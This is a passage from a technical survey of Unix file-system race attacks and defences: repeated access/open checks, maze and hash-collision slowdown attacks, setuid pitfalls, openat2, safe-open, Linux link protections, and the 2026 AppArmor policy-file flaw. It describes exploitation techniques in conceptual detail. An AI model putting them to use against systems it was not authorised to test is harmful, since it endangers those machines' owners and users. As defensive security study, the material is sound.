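The aim was a repair that worked on every Unix without a change to the kernel. A setuid program could already switch to the user's identity before opening the file, but the calls for this behaved differently between Unix systems and sometimes failed without reporting an error. The program could also start a child process that permanently gave up root privileges, opened the file and passed back the descriptor, but starting a process is slow.

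### Why repeated checks can't give certainty

Dean and Hu first proved a piece of folklore, that no number of checks is enough if Mike always gets a turn between any two of the program's calls. He puts his own file under the name before each permission check and swaps in the protected file afterward. Each check is made on a file he may read, and all the other calls reach the same protected file, so the program can't detect any inconsistency.

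The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The program can find out whether the user may open a file only through the file's name.
2. No call checks permission and returns a descriptor in one step.
3. Mike can win every race.

Switching identities or changing the kernel would break one of the first two assumptions. Dean and Hu kept both and replaced the third with the assumption that Mike wins each race with some probability *p*.

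### The arithmetic of repetition

Their method works like this:

1. Call `access` on the name and stop if the user may not read the file.
2. Open the name and note the file's device and i-node numbers from the descriptor.
3. Repeat both calls *k* times. After each `open`, compare the new file with the first one and stop if they differ.

With *k* = 1, the program calls `access`, `open`, `access` and `open`. Mike needs his own file in place for the first call, the protected file for the second, his own for the third and the protected file again for the fourth, so he has to make three well-timed switches. In general he has to win 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and equally hard, his chance of winning them all is

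```
p^(2k+1)
```

The table below uses *p* = 0.1, the high end of what Dean and Hu measured. The times in the last column are based on 13 hours for a million attempts, the rate on one of their machines, and leave out the extra time that more rounds take.

| Rounds (*k*) | Races to win | Chance per attempt | Average time until Mike succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Half a second |
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 47 seconds |
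| 3 | 7 | 1 in 10 million | 5 days |
| 7 | 15 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million years |

Dean and Hu suggested *k* = 7 rounds. Each round adds a little work for the program but makes the attacker's task a hundred times harder. They compared this to cryptography, where each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

The method works only for calls that a program can safely repeat. It can't protect a program creating a temporary file, for example, because exclusive creation fails the second time.

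### How hard is a single race?

To measure *p*, Dean and Hu attacked a small setuid program that used the plain `access` and `open` pair:

| Machine | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one 500 MHz processor | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| FreeBSD, one 500 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| SunOS, one 40 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| Solaris, two 300 MHz processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

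On a machine with one processor, Mike's process can run only while the victim's is paused. The kernel typically lets a process run for tens of milliseconds at a time, and a fast processor finishes both calls in a tiny fraction of that. The old SunOS machine was slower, so a pause was more likely to fall between the calls. With two processors, both processes can run at once, so Mike doesn't have to wait for a pause.

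Dean and Hu never saw an attack succeed with *k* = 1 on any of these machines, so they couldn't test the formula directly. They added short pauses to the victim to make the races easier. When the pauses were regular, a well-tuned attacker won nearly every time, even with moderately large *k*. When the victim chose at random between one pause and two, the attacker's successes on Linux fell from 99,992 in 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one round and 550 with five. Extra rounds therefore multiplied the difficulty, as long as the attacker couldn't tell how far the victim had got.

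Dean and Hu's victim program was a best case, with only 15 instructions of its own between the two calls. Wei and Pu attacked programs that people use, the installed versions of `rpm` and the text editor `vi`, and found attack windows on the order of milliseconds, long enough for millions of instructions.

Wei and Pu also went through the Linux file calls that take a path name and listed 224 pairs in which the second call relies on something the first established, leaving a gap to attack. The pairs include deleting a file and then creating one, and creating a file and then changing its owner by name. Wei and Pu still considered such flaws hard to exploit, because the attacker's code has to run inside a narrow window.

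### Making the kernel slow

Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) replied to Dean and Hu in a paper that reused their title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, and showed that an attacker could widen the race window himself.

Repeated checks make the race harder for Mike to win in two ways. The kernel keeps recently read directories in memory, so it resolves a path much faster the second time and leaves him no time to act. He also has to know which call the program has reached.

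Mike can solve the first problem because he supplies the path, and the path determines how much work the kernel must do. Borisov and colleagues built deep trees of nested directories and joined them with symbolic links into a "maze". On Linux 2.6, a single name could lead through more than 80,000 directories, which took up about 327 megabytes on disk. If even one of them is missing from memory, the kernel suspends the program while it reads the disk, and Mike's process can run. Each call in the sequence goes through a different maze, so the directories the kernel read for one call don't speed up the next.

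Mike can solve the second problem because Unix records when a process last followed a symbolic link. He puts a link at the entrance to each maze and watches its access time. When the time changes, the program has entered the maze and will be busy for a while. He then redirects the start of the path to the next maze. The call in progress has already passed that point, so his change affects only the next call.

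Borisov and colleagues included Dean and Hu's random delays in the program they attacked. The delays didn't help, because the attacker no longer has to predict when the program will make its next call. He waits until he sees that the call has started.

They also tried a stronger defence, in which the program chooses at random in each round whether to call `access` or `open`. Mike now has to know which call is in progress. On Linux and FreeBSD he can find out, because `access` temporarily gives the process the real user's identity for its permission checks, and any user can look up the IDs of a running process. He then takes a link at the far end of the maze, which the kernel hasn't reached yet, and points it to whichever file that call needs.

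The table gives the number of successful attacks in 100 trials:

| Defence | Rounds (*k*) | Linux 2.6.8 | FreeBSD 4.10 | Solaris 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of calls | 7 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Fixed order of calls | 100 | 22 | 100 | 83 |
| Random order of calls | 100 | 19 | 88 | 77 |
| Fixed order of calls | 1,000 | 83 | Not reported | Not reported |

The formula had predicted about one success in 10¹⁵ attempts for the first row.

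### Why the rounds are no longer independent

The chance of winning a series of races is always the chance of winning the first, times the chance of winning the second after winning the first, and so on. Dean and Hu used the same measured number, *p*, for each of these factors. They admitted that independence was "obviously not realistic", but argued that some dependence would not fundamentally change the result, because the chance of winning them all would still be a product of 2*k* + 1 probabilities.

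That is true, but the product is small only if the factors are well below 1. In a maze attack, the outcome of every race depends on whether the kernel has to stop and read the disk, and Mike has arranged for that to happen in every round. If his mazes are big enough for him to win the first race, they are probably big enough for the second, so repeating the test gives the program almost no new information.

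By the formula, Mike must win a single race about 99.9% of the time on average to win 98% of trials with fifteen races in each. Dean and Hu's attacker on Linux had won one race in 1.5 million.

The Linux results for 100 and 1,000 rounds are even harder to reconcile with independent races. If each race had a fixed difficulty, ten times as many rounds would have lowered the attacker's success rate, but it rose from 22% to 83%. Borisov and colleagues had used mazes of 7,000 directories in the longer test instead of 400, and the larger mazes more than made up for the 900 additional rounds.

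More rounds also removed the defence's speed advantage. On Linux, the plain pair of calls took 3 microseconds, while Dean and Hu's method took 30 with *k* = 7 and 393 with *k* = 100. Opening the file in a child process took 135 microseconds, and its safety did not depend on chance.

Tsafrir and colleagues quote a note on Hu's publication list in which he wrote that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". He added that the theory was still valid but relied on the attacker sometimes losing.

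### Checking one component at a time

In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues, including David Wagner, one of the maze's inventors, tried to restore that condition. They observed that an attacker can control how long a call takes when a program passes a whole path to the kernel. Their program resolves the path itself and runs a short series of checks on each component before moving to the next.

For the path `/f1/f2/f3` and two rounds, the order of lookups changes as follows:

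| Method | Order in which the kernel looks up the components |
|---|---|
| Dean and Hu | `/`, `f1`, `f2`, `f3`, `/`, `f1`, `f2`, `f3` |
| Tsafrir and colleagues | `/`, `/`, `f1`, `f1`, `f2`, `f2`, `f3`, `f3` |

In the first row, the time between two visits to `f1` grows with the length of the path, which Mike controls. In the second, the visits follow each other directly, so the component is probably still in memory.

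A component may be a symbolic link to a maze, so the program calls `lstat`, which doesn't follow links. If the component is a link, the program reads the target and works through that path the same way, one component at a time. Otherwise it runs the repeated `access` and `open` checks on that single name, and confirms in every round that the name hasn't become a link. It then enters the directory through the descriptor it just opened.

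To test this, Tsafrir and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage no real attacker would have. The defending program announced each step in memory the attacker could read, so the attacker always knew which call was coming. They ran 2,904 experiments on each of five multiprocessor machines, with up to six attackers at once. The best attacker won nearly 6% of rounds.

If a round takes time *t* and the attacker wins it with probability *p*, the average time until he wins *k* rounds in a row is roughly

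```
t / p^k
```

With *t* = 3 milliseconds and *p* = 5%, for example, nine rounds would keep an attacker out for about 49 years. An attacker who slows the program down to win more often also makes each round longer, which partly offsets the gain.

The measured values imply that the most successful attacker on a local disk would have needed just over a month to win seven rounds, 2.5 years to win eight and 53 years to win nine. Attacks on files on a network server would have been faster, taking only about ten months to win nine rounds on one Linux machine and six years to win ten.

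These estimates again come from measuring one round and raising the result to the power *k*, so they also assume that winning one round doesn't help win the next. Tsafrir and colleagues said the experiment was not a proof. Their defence depended on attackers being unable to "systematically and consistently slow down the defender" when it looked up one name at a time.

### Making a single name slow

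A year later, *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Cai, Gui and Johnson, 2009) showed a way to do that. Rob Johnson had also worked on the maze attack.

Their method slows the program down by exploiting the kernel's cache of names it has looked up, which is meant to keep the program fast. The kernel calculates a number from each name and keeps all names with the same number in one list. These lists are normally short, but the calculation is predictable, so Mike can create a great many files whose names produce the same number. The kernel then has to search a very long list to find one of them, even if the path has only one component and nothing has to come from the disk.

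This removed the condition that the 53-year estimate depended on. In the 2008 experiment, the attacker could tell from shared memory exactly when to act, but he had no way to slow the lookup of an ordinary name.

The same attack broke a defence inside the kernel. *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Tsyrklevich and Yee, 2003) describes a module for OpenBSD, a security-focused version of Unix. The module watched every process's file calls and tried to recognise when two calls by one program belonged together. If another process was about to interfere, for example by deleting a file that the program had just checked with `access`, the module suspended the interfering process for a while so that the program could finish.

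They had considered killing processes, but an attacker could then trick the system into killing innocent ones. They had also considered locking the file system during every sensitive sequence, but that would be slow and might bring programs to a standstill. A delay does little harm if the alarm is false, because both processes eventually continue.

But a delay protects the program only if the program finishes before the delay ends. Tsyrklevich and Yee conceded this and made the delay longer on busy machines, but their module didn't check whether the program had finished. It also stopped protecting a pair of calls after a time limit. An attacker who can slow the program down can outlast both the delay and the time limit. The module also had a small race, since an attacker could change the file name after the module read it and before the original system call did.

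Cai, Gui and Johnson argued that every detector of this kind has this problem. Unless the kernel has a model of the program it protects, it can't reliably tell which calls belong together or when the program has finished with a file, so its protection will be imperfect.

### Odds that the attacker can change

The comparison with cryptography fails because an attacker can improve his chance of winning each race. Someone guessing a key can make more guesses, but can't make any single guess more likely to be right. The chance of winning a race depends on the machine, the path Mike supplies and his skill as an attacker. Dean and Hu's figure of 14 successes in a million attempts applied only to the best attack they had been able to tune. Tsafrir and colleagues tested a much stronger attacker, but their figure of 6% was also a limit only for the methods they had tried.

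Randomness helps only if the attacker can't observe the random choice in time to react. A cryptographic key stays secret while an attacker guesses. On Linux and FreeBSD, however, the attacker could tell from access times when a system call had begun, and from the process's user IDs which call it was, before the call finished.

The attacks effectively restored the third assumption in Dean and Hu's proof, that the attacker can win every race. Under that assumption, no number of rounds is enough, and a safe repair has to break one of the other two. Tsafrir and colleagues had already seen one way to do this. Their program walked the path itself, so it could read each component's owner and permission bits through an open descriptor and decide without calling `access`. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues took up this approach in a follow-up report, *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode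 Path Resolution*.

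## Which repairs work, and what does each assume?

Dean and Hu's proof assumed that no single call both checks the invoking user's permission and returns a file descriptor. An ordinary `open` does both if the process has that user's identity when it makes the call. Where that isn't possible, a program can open the file once and use only that descriptor, or restrict how the kernel resolves its path. The kernel can also restrict links for every program on the machine. Each repair assumes something about the attacker, and several don't help when attacker and victim have the same user ID.

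### Opening the file as the caller

To open a file for Mike, a setuid-root program sets its effective user ID to his, calls `open` and switches back. The kernel applies Mike's permissions to every directory on the path and to the file itself, so even if he switches links during the call, the program can open only what he could have opened without it.

Here the program can choose between two authorities, which Hardy's compiler couldn't do. But it chooses by changing its own identity, and the `open` request still doesn't specify which authority to use. *Where Do You Want to Go Today?* (Chari, Halevi and Venema, 2010) cites a proposal by Mazières and Kaashoek for system calls that let a program specify its credentials each time, which would put the choice in the request.

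For years, programmers misused the calls that change a process's user ID. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) traced the misuse to how those calls had developed. Early Unix had only `setuid`, and a process that gave up root with it couldn't get root back. System V added the saved user ID and `seteuid`, which changes only the effective ID. Berkeley's 4.2BSD instead let a process swap its real and effective IDs with `setreuid`. Later systems combined parts of both designs, and POSIX left each system to decide which processes had the "appropriate privileges" to set all three user IDs with `setuid`.

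Chen and colleagues compared Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4. They found reading the kernels' source code laborious and error-prone, so they wrote a program that put a process into each combination of user IDs, tried every call from there and recorded the result. The table shows what happens when a program calls `setuid` with Mike's ID, intending to give up its special authority for good:

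| The program that Mike started | Linux and Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Setuid root, with root as its effective ID | All three IDs become Mike's | All three IDs become Mike's |
| Setuid root, but it has already switched its effective ID to Mike's | The saved ID stays root, so the program can become root again | All three IDs become Mike's |
| Setuid to the user "games" | The saved ID stays "games" | All three IDs become Mike's |

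The call returns success in every case, so checking only for errors won't reveal that a program has kept its authority. The comparison also exposed mistakes in the manual pages and a flaw in Linux. After an unusual sequence of calls, a process could give up root in all three IDs but keep it in the filesystem ID, which Linux uses for file permissions.

sendmail failed to give up its privileges in two different ways. Version 8.10.1 was setuid root and called `setuid` before it acted on a user's requests. On Linux before 2.2.16, a malicious user could start sendmail without the Linux capability for changing user IDs, and `setuid` then changed only the effective ID. Version 8.12.0 no longer ran as root for ordinary users. It used the privileges of a group that could write to the mail queue, and gave them up with `setgid`, the equivalent call for groups. Because the process was no longer root,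 this call also left the saved ID unchanged. By taking root away from sendmail, its developers had disabled the code that dropped its remaining privileges.

In both cases the attacker needed a second flaw, such as a buffer overrun, to run his own code inside sendmail and reclaim the saved ID. A temporary switch therefore stops Mike from misdirecting a program but not from taking it over, as the overlong argument did with `lpr`. To protect against a takeover, the program has to give up its authority permanently or have a child process that has done so open the file. *Solutions to TOCTTOU* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, describes the child process as the old portable method and says that programs can now use `seteuid` if they are careful.

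Chen and colleagues recommended `setresuid`, which sets all three IDs explicitly and either changes everything requested or nothing. They also advised programmers to:

- give up group privileges before user privileges, because a process that is no longer root may be unable to drop its groups
- read the IDs back after every change
- confirm, after a permanent change, that an attempt to become root again fails.

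Changing identity has two limits that better system calls can't remove. The program must know who its caller is, which is a problem for a daemon. It also can't use the caller's identity for files that only the program may touch, such as files in a spool directory. A mail program needs root's authority to append a letter to `/var/mail/root`. Chari and colleagues argued that such a program isn't a confused deputy, because it knows it is using root's privileges to write that mailbox. It does count as a confused deputy under the test that also covers Mike's link at `/tmp/report`, and in both cases choosing which authority to use doesn't prevent the attack.

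### Checking the file that is already open

A program that has to keep its own authority can at least make sure the file it checks is the file it uses. It opens the file once, examines it with `fstat` and does everything else through the descriptor, as sendmail did after its `fchmod` repair. An attacker who later points the name at another file can't redirect the program.

Because the program opens the file before checking it, the open itself must not do any damage. Chari and colleagues describe two ways it can. First, a program that opens a file with the flag `O_TRUNC`, which empties an existing file, may discover only afterwards that it has emptied the wrong one. It should open the file without the flag, check it and then empty it through the descriptor. Second, Mike may put a FIFO (a special file through which processes exchange data) under the name, and the open may then wait indefinitely.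 The flag `O_NONBLOCK` prevents this, but only the programmer knows whether the program ever needs to wait.

Some operations have no equivalent that takes a descriptor. Deletion, for example, removes a directory entry, so a program has to name the entry.

The check is also limited to what the descriptor reveals, mainly the file's type, owner, permission bits and number of hard links. Postfix, Venema's mail program, refuses a mailbox that is a symbolic link or has more than one hard link. This works in `/var/mail`, where every mailbox should be an ordinary file with one name. Chari and colleagues found the rule too strict for general use, because some software uses hard links legitimately. Old Usenet programs, for example, stored an article once and linked it into each newsgroup's directory. Under such a rule, Mike could also make any file unusable by adding a hard link to it.

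The rule is also not strict enough. If Mike has made `/tmp/build` a link to `/etc`, a program that opens `/tmp/build/report` reaches `/etc/report`, which may be an ordinary file with a single name and so satisfy the rule.

### Restricting the route to the file

The flag `O_NOFOLLOW` makes an open fail if the final component of the path is a symbolic link, according to the definition Weimer (2020) added to the GNU C library documentation in *manual*. It therefore protects `/tmp/report` against Mike's link, but not `/tmp/build/report` if `build` is the link. It doesn't affect hard links.

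Sarai's *Securing Path Resolution* uses the path `/foo/bar/shadow` to show why programs can't easily fill this gap themselves. If `shadow` is a link, `O_NOFOLLOW` stops the open. If `bar` is a link, the program can examine the path first and replace it with a cleaned version. But neither precaution works if Mike turns `bar` into a link while the kernel is resolving the cleaned path. Sarai lists four catalogued flaws as examples and expects many more are undiscovered.

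A program can avoid the gap by walking the path itself with `openat`, which looks up a name relative to a directory the program already has open. The program opens each directory from the descriptor of the previous one and refuses links at every step. If Mike renames a directory the program has already entered, the descriptor still refers to the same directory. `openat` doesn't confine the program by itself. If the program passes it a path containing several names, the kernel still follows links and `..` (the entry for the parent directory), and if the path begins with a slash, the kernel ignores the open directory.

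Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which lets a program set rules for the whole walk in a single call. The flags in Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* give the following results for a program that has `/srv/jobs` open. The last row follows from how hard links work, since a hard link is an ordinary entry in the directory:

| What the program asks for | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` |
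|---|---|---|---|
| `today`, a link to `monday/report` in the same directory | Opens it | Opens it | Refuses |
| `today`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | Refuses | Looks for `/srv/jobs/etc/passwd` | Refuses |
| `../billing` | Refuses | Looks for `/srv/jobs/billing` | Looks for `/srv/billing` |
| `today`, a hard link to `/etc/passwd` | Opens the password file | Opens the password file | Opens the password file |

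Of two more flags, one blocks entry into another mounted file system and the other blocks "magic links", special entries in `/proc` that can lead out of a container.

Mike can still move directories while the kernel is processing a `..`. If the kernel can't be sure that the walk has stayed inside the directory, it returns an error, and the program may try again. Retrying is safe here, unlike in Dean and Hu's method, because the kernel treats an uncertain result as a failure. Mike can keep the program from opening its file, but he can't use the uncertainty to get out of the directory.

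FreeBSD's first flag of this kind, `O_BENEATH`, had a well-known bug that made it insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one based on the Linux version. On Linux, the GNU C library provides no function for `openat2`, so programmers must call it through the general-purpose `syscall` function. The manual also warns against using `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` everywhere, because users rely on symlinks and a later system release may add one to a path that had none.

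Hardy considered a rule like `RESOLVE_BENEATH` for the compiler and rejected it because users had good reasons to send output to other directories. The flag enforces the rule reliably, but his objection still applies. The flag suits a program that knows where the caller's files belong, such as one that unpacks an archive into a new directory, but not xterm, whose users may keep a log anywhere. It also doesn't protect files inside the directory that the caller shouldn't touch, and SYSX contained such files.

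### Judging a path by who can change it

Chari and colleagues wanted a rule that works without knowing what a program is for. They define the manipulators of a path as all users who own, or can write to, any directory that the kernel visits while resolving it. A path is safe for a user if its only manipulators are that user and root. Their function, `safe-open`, walks the path as follows:

1. It starts at the root directory in safe mode, in which it follows links and `..` as usual.
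2. It checks each directory it visits. If the owner is neither root nor the process's effective user, or if the group or everyone can write to the directory, it switches to unsafe mode and stays there.
3. In unsafe mode it refuses symbolic links and `..`, and it doesn't open a file that has more than one hard link.

A root process can therefore still open an ordinary file in `/tmp`, but a link there can't redirect it elsewhere. `safe-open` guarantees that if a file has a safe name for a user, it will not open the file for that user through an unsafe name.

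Suppose a root process uses `safe-open` on an unsafe name that leads to `/etc/passwd`. If the password file has several hard links, `safe-open` refuses because it reaches the file in unsafe mode. If the file has only one hard link, the only route to it without symbolic links or `..` is through `/` and `/etc`, which are both safe. The unsafe name must therefore have passed through some other directory. Getting from there to `/` or `/etc` requires a symbolic link or `..`, and `safe-open` refuses both.

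Mike can't defeat `safe-open` with good timing. He can change the directories he controls, but he can't make them count as safe, because only root can give a directory to another owner. However, if Mike plants a link in a directory that everyone can write to, and an administrator later removes the public write permission, `safe-open` will treat the directory as safe and follow the link. The guarantee also fails if the same file system appears at both a safe and an unsafe place in the directory tree.

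According to Chari and colleagues, `safe-open` would have stopped all 177 link flaws listed in the US National Vulnerability Database since the start of 2008. To find out what it would break, they ran Fedora, Ubuntu and FreeBSD with a library that recorded each violation but let the operation continue. They found few violations, most of them due to unusual directory permissions.

Such a log shows which programs would be refused, but not how they would handle the refusal. The result was also less favourable on the one production machine they tried. It ran a web site that several people maintained together, using group-writable directories with many links between them, and `safe-open` would have broken the site. They proposed a looser version that follows such links and refuses only if the file they lead to also has a safe name.

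The tests also revealed new weaknesses. For example, the printing system CUPS wrote its state files as root in a directory that its unprivileged helper programs could write to. An attacker who took over a helper could replace a state file with a link and make CUPS overwrite another file as root.

### The Linux rule for links in `/tmp`

Chari and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect every program to defend itself and preferred to build protection into the system. Linux did this in 2012 with a narrower rule that applies only to links in shared directories such as `/tmp`.

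In his July 2012 patch, Cook traced the idea to an August 1996 Bugtraq message by Zygo Blaxell. Others raised it again in 1996, 1997 and 2005. Openwall and grsecurity, two sets of security patches for Linux, already contained the restrictions.

Cook (2010), in *fs*, moved the check into the kernel's common layer for all file systems and left it off by default. Cook (2011), in *fs*, offered another version for that layer in case the check didn't end up in Yama, a separate security module. Developers had disagreed about where the check belonged. The objections answered in the 2012 patch include both that it belongs in the common layer and that it belongs in a security module, and each is used to answer the other.

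In the 2012 code, a function called `may_follow_link` runs four tests in order. The kernel follows the link at the first "yes" and denies access if there is none:

| Case | 1. Is the protection off? | 2. Does the process's user own the link? | 3. Is the directory either not sticky or not writable by everyone? | 4. Does the directory's owner own the link? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root's nightly script opens `/tmp/report`, which is Mike's link to `/etc/passwd` | No | No | No | No | Denied |
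| The same, on a machine with the protection off | Yes | | | | Follows the link |
| Mike's own program opens his link in `/tmp` | No | Yes | | | Follows the link |
| xterm, running as root, opens `/home/mike/log`, which is Mike's link to `/etc/passwd` | No | No | Yes | | Follows the link |
| Anna's program opens a link that root made in `/tmp` | No | No | No | Yes | Follows the link |

The rule also applies to root, which is essential because root's programs are the most valuable targets. The fourth row shows that the rule doesn't stop the xterm attack, because Mike's home directory isn't shared.

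Like `O_NOFOLLOW`, the rule also ignores links in the middle of a path. The 2011 version explicitly skipped them, and the 2012 patch added the test only where the kernel handles the last component. If `/tmp/build` is Mike's link to `/etc`, a root program that tries to open `/tmp/build/report` still opens `/etc/report`.

### Hard links need a different rule

The kernel can't apply these tests to a hard link, because a hard link has no owner of its own. The rule for hard links therefore restricts who can create them, in every directory. Users may link to a file they own. They may also link to an ordinary file they can both read and write, unless it has the setuid bit or is an executable with the setgid bit.

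In Ubuntu's example of the danger outside `/tmp`, `/etc` and `/home` are on the same partition. A user could make a hard link in his home directory to `/etc/shadow`, the file of encrypted passwords, and a privileged program that is careful about symbolic links might still open it. Cook described another danger. If a setuid program has a flaw, a user can make a hard link to it, and when the administrator installs a corrected version, the old program remains available through the user's link with its setuid bit intact. The rule acts only when somebody creates a link, so it doesn't affect existing links.

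Linux later added a third restriction for the attack in which Mike creates `/tmp/report` as an ordinary file. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the setting `protected_regular` makes the kernel refuse to open a file with `O_CREAT` if the file already exists in a shared sticky directory and belongs to neither the process's user nor the directory's owner.

### Objections to the kernel rule

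Besides the objection that programs should just use `mkstemp`, some developers said that the symbolic-link rule violated POSIX. Cook replied that POSIX hadn't considered the situation, and that following a broken specification wasn't worth the loss of security. For hard links he could quote the standard, which allows a system to require access to the existing file.

The most practical objection was that the change might break unknown applications. Cook answered that such applications would be easy to spot and fix, unlike vulnerable ones. He added that nobody had yet found a program that relied on following other people's links in `/tmp`. The hard-link rule had broken some versions of the `at` daemon but otherwise caused no trouble in a year and a half on Ubuntu.

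Three months later, Holger Kiehl reported that the hard-link rule, on by default since Linux 3.6, had broken AFD, his program for distributing files. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, replied that there had been one earlier report and that other users might have had odd failures without realising the cause (Torvalds, 2012, *Enabling hardlink restrictions to the Linux VFS in 3.6 by default*). This contradicts Cook's claim that the breakage would be easy to spot. Torvalds turned both protections off by default the same day, although the only program he named had failed because of the hard-link rule. He told distributions that they could turn the protections back on at boot (Torvalds, 2012, *VFS*).

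A week later, a Debian patch by Hutchings (2012, *fs*) reversed the change. So the objection only decided who chooses the default. Whether Mike's link in `/tmp` works on a particular machine depends on its distribution and administrator.

### When attacker and victim have the same user ID

The kernel rule assumes that the attacker and the victim have different user IDs. Under the second test, the kernel follows a link if the link's owner matches the process's user. A match normally means that a user is following his own link, which is harmless if he made it himself.

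A user may own a link that someone else designed. Suppose Anna unpacks a stranger's archive in `/tmp`, and it contains a symbolic link to a file in her home directory. The unpacking program runs as Anna, so she owns the link. If another of her programs then writes to that name, the kernel lets it overwrite her file. `safe-open` would refuse this link because everyone can write to `/tmp`, but it would follow the link if Anna had unpacked the archive in her home directory, where only she and root can write. Her program can't switch to the stranger's identity, because the stranger has no account on the machine.

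`O_NOFOLLOW` and `openat2` don't compare user IDs, so they still work here. A program that uses `RESOLVE_BENEATH` to keep its writes inside the unpacked directory would refuse to follow the stranger's link. These checks help against someone who supplies names and links but can't run programs as Anna. A hostile process running as Anna can normally open her files without a deputy. Chari and colleagues considered protection between processes with the same effective user ID "virtually impossible" on most POSIX systems, and didn't attempt it even where the victim had extra group privileges.

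| Repair | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file under the caller's identity | The caller makes the program open a file that he can't open himself | The program knows who the caller is, his user ID differs from the program's own, and he can't run code inside the program |
| Checking and using one descriptor | A switch between the check and the use | Opening the wrong file does no harm, and the program can recognise the right one |
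| `O_NOFOLLOW` | A symbolic link as the last component | The attacker can't redirect an earlier directory or plant a hard link |
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Paths and symbolic links that lead out of a chosen directory | The attacker may affect everything inside the directory, and it contains no hostile hard links |
| `safe-open` | Links in directories that others can change, if they lead to a file with a safe name | The attacker has a different user ID, and nobody tightens the permissions on a directory where he has planted a link |
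| Linux's `protected_symlinks` | A symbolic link in a shared sticky directory, as the last component | The attacker has a different user ID and doesn't own the directory, and the setting is on |
| Linux's `protected_hardlinks` | New hard links to files that the attacker neither owns nor can read and write | The attacker has a different user ID, and the setting was on when he tried to make the link |

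## Does handing over an open file instead of a name remove the confusion?

Most of the attacks so far work because a privileged program looks up a name whose meaning Mike controls. If somebody else opens the file and hands the program a descriptor, the program has no name to look up, and Mike can't redirect the descriptor to another file. UT Austin's lecture slides apply this to Hardy's compiler by having a launcher with little authority open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. The next slide is titled "Confusion clears".

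Unix users hand open files to programs every day. By convention, a process reads input from descriptor 0, writes output to descriptor 1 and writes error messages to descriptor 2. When Mike sends a command's output to a file, his shell opens the file and the command inherits it as descriptor 1. With ordinary files this is safe even if the command is setuid root, because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a file and doesn't check again at each write. In a note in the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 3.8.10* (2013), Torvalds described the normal Unix rule that the opener determines the permissions and the descriptor can then go to another process. Mike can't open the password file for writing, so he has no writable descriptor for it to pass on.

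Handing over an open file instead of a name protects the file only if the kernel checks permission when the file is opened. For some special files, Linux did not check until the write.

### Policy files that anyone could open

AppArmor is a part of the Linux kernel that limits individual programs to the actions listed in a profile. Administrators load, replace and remove profiles by writing to three pseudo-files, which have no contents on disk. When a process writes to one, the kernel runs some of its own code on the data.

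Qualys' *CrackArmor* (March 2026) reported that any user could open these three files for writing. An ordinary user's write then failed, because the kernel checked at that point whether the writing process was allowed to manage policy. Mike could get around this check by starting a setuid-root program with his open descriptor as its output. When the program printed something, the kernel checked the program's identity and accepted the data.

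Qualys first tried this with the error output of `su`. The kernel's error changed from "not policy admin" to "profile does not exist" because it had accepted `su` as an administrator and was now treating `su`'s error message as the name of a profile to remove.

To load a profile of his own, Mike needs a privileged program that will print exactly the bytes he wants. `su` has an option that runs a command in a separate terminal and copies the command's output to `su`'s own output. Mike is allowed to use it to switch to his own account with his own password. The command then runs with his identity, but `su` does the copying as root.

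Qualys used this method to remove the profile that protected the system's logging service and to load an empty profile for the remote login service, which blocked all remote logins. The kernel code that reads profiles also had memory errors, two of which let an ordinary user become root on Debian 13.1.

The flaw meets all three parts of the test for a confused deputy. `su` has authority over policy and Mike doesn't, Mike chose the file it writes to, and the write request contains only a descriptor number and some data. But `su` doesn't look up a name for that file, and nothing changes between a check and a use, so `O_NOFOLLOW` and `openat2` can't help.

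### A descriptor without the permission

Hardy wrote that a capability "both identifies the file and authorizes" the writing. The AppArmor descriptor only identified the file, and whether a write succeeded depended on which process held the descriptor at the time. Mike chose the file and `su` supplied the authority to write to it, as the user and the compiler had done at Tymshare.

Linux records the opener's credentials with every open file. The kernel developers' fix, which Keerthana K (2026) adapted for Linux 6.1 in *apparmor*, uses that record to reject a write to the policy files unless the writer's privileges are a subset of the opener's. The kernel compares their AppArmor restrictions and five sets of Linux capabilities, and requires the writer and opener to be in the same user namespace (a group of processes with its own numbering of users).

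The developers couldn't reserve the files for root, because some processes that aren't root need to load profiles into separate policy namespaces. They had already applied the subset rule to processes with their own profile, but unrestricted processes could bypass it.

The table compares the policy files with an ordinary file that only root may write:

| Who opens the file | Who writes to it | Ordinary file | Policy file before the repair | Policy file after the repair |
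|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike | Mike | The open fails | The write fails | The write fails |
| Mike | A setuid-root program | The open fails | The write succeeds | The write fails |
| Root | Root | The write succeeds | The write succeeds | The write succeeds |
| Root | A helper with no authority over policy | The write succeeds | The write fails | The write fails |

The last row shows that the repaired policy file still doesn't behave like a capability. Root can open an ordinary file and let an unprivileged helper write to only that file. This doesn't work with the policy files because the kernel also checks the writer. The repair removes the confusion by requiring both the opener and the writer to have the authority, so it also prevents root from delegating the task.

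### Nine years of exposure

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-23268* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, the problem began with Linux 4.11, released in 2017. According to the patch, it came from a change that gave each policy namespace its own control files. Linux 6.6.130, 6.12.77, 6.18.18 and 6.19.8 contain the fix. On 2 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in *apparmor* that he was still waiting for a correct set of patches for the older 6.1 series before he could apply them there and turn to 5.10 and 5.15.

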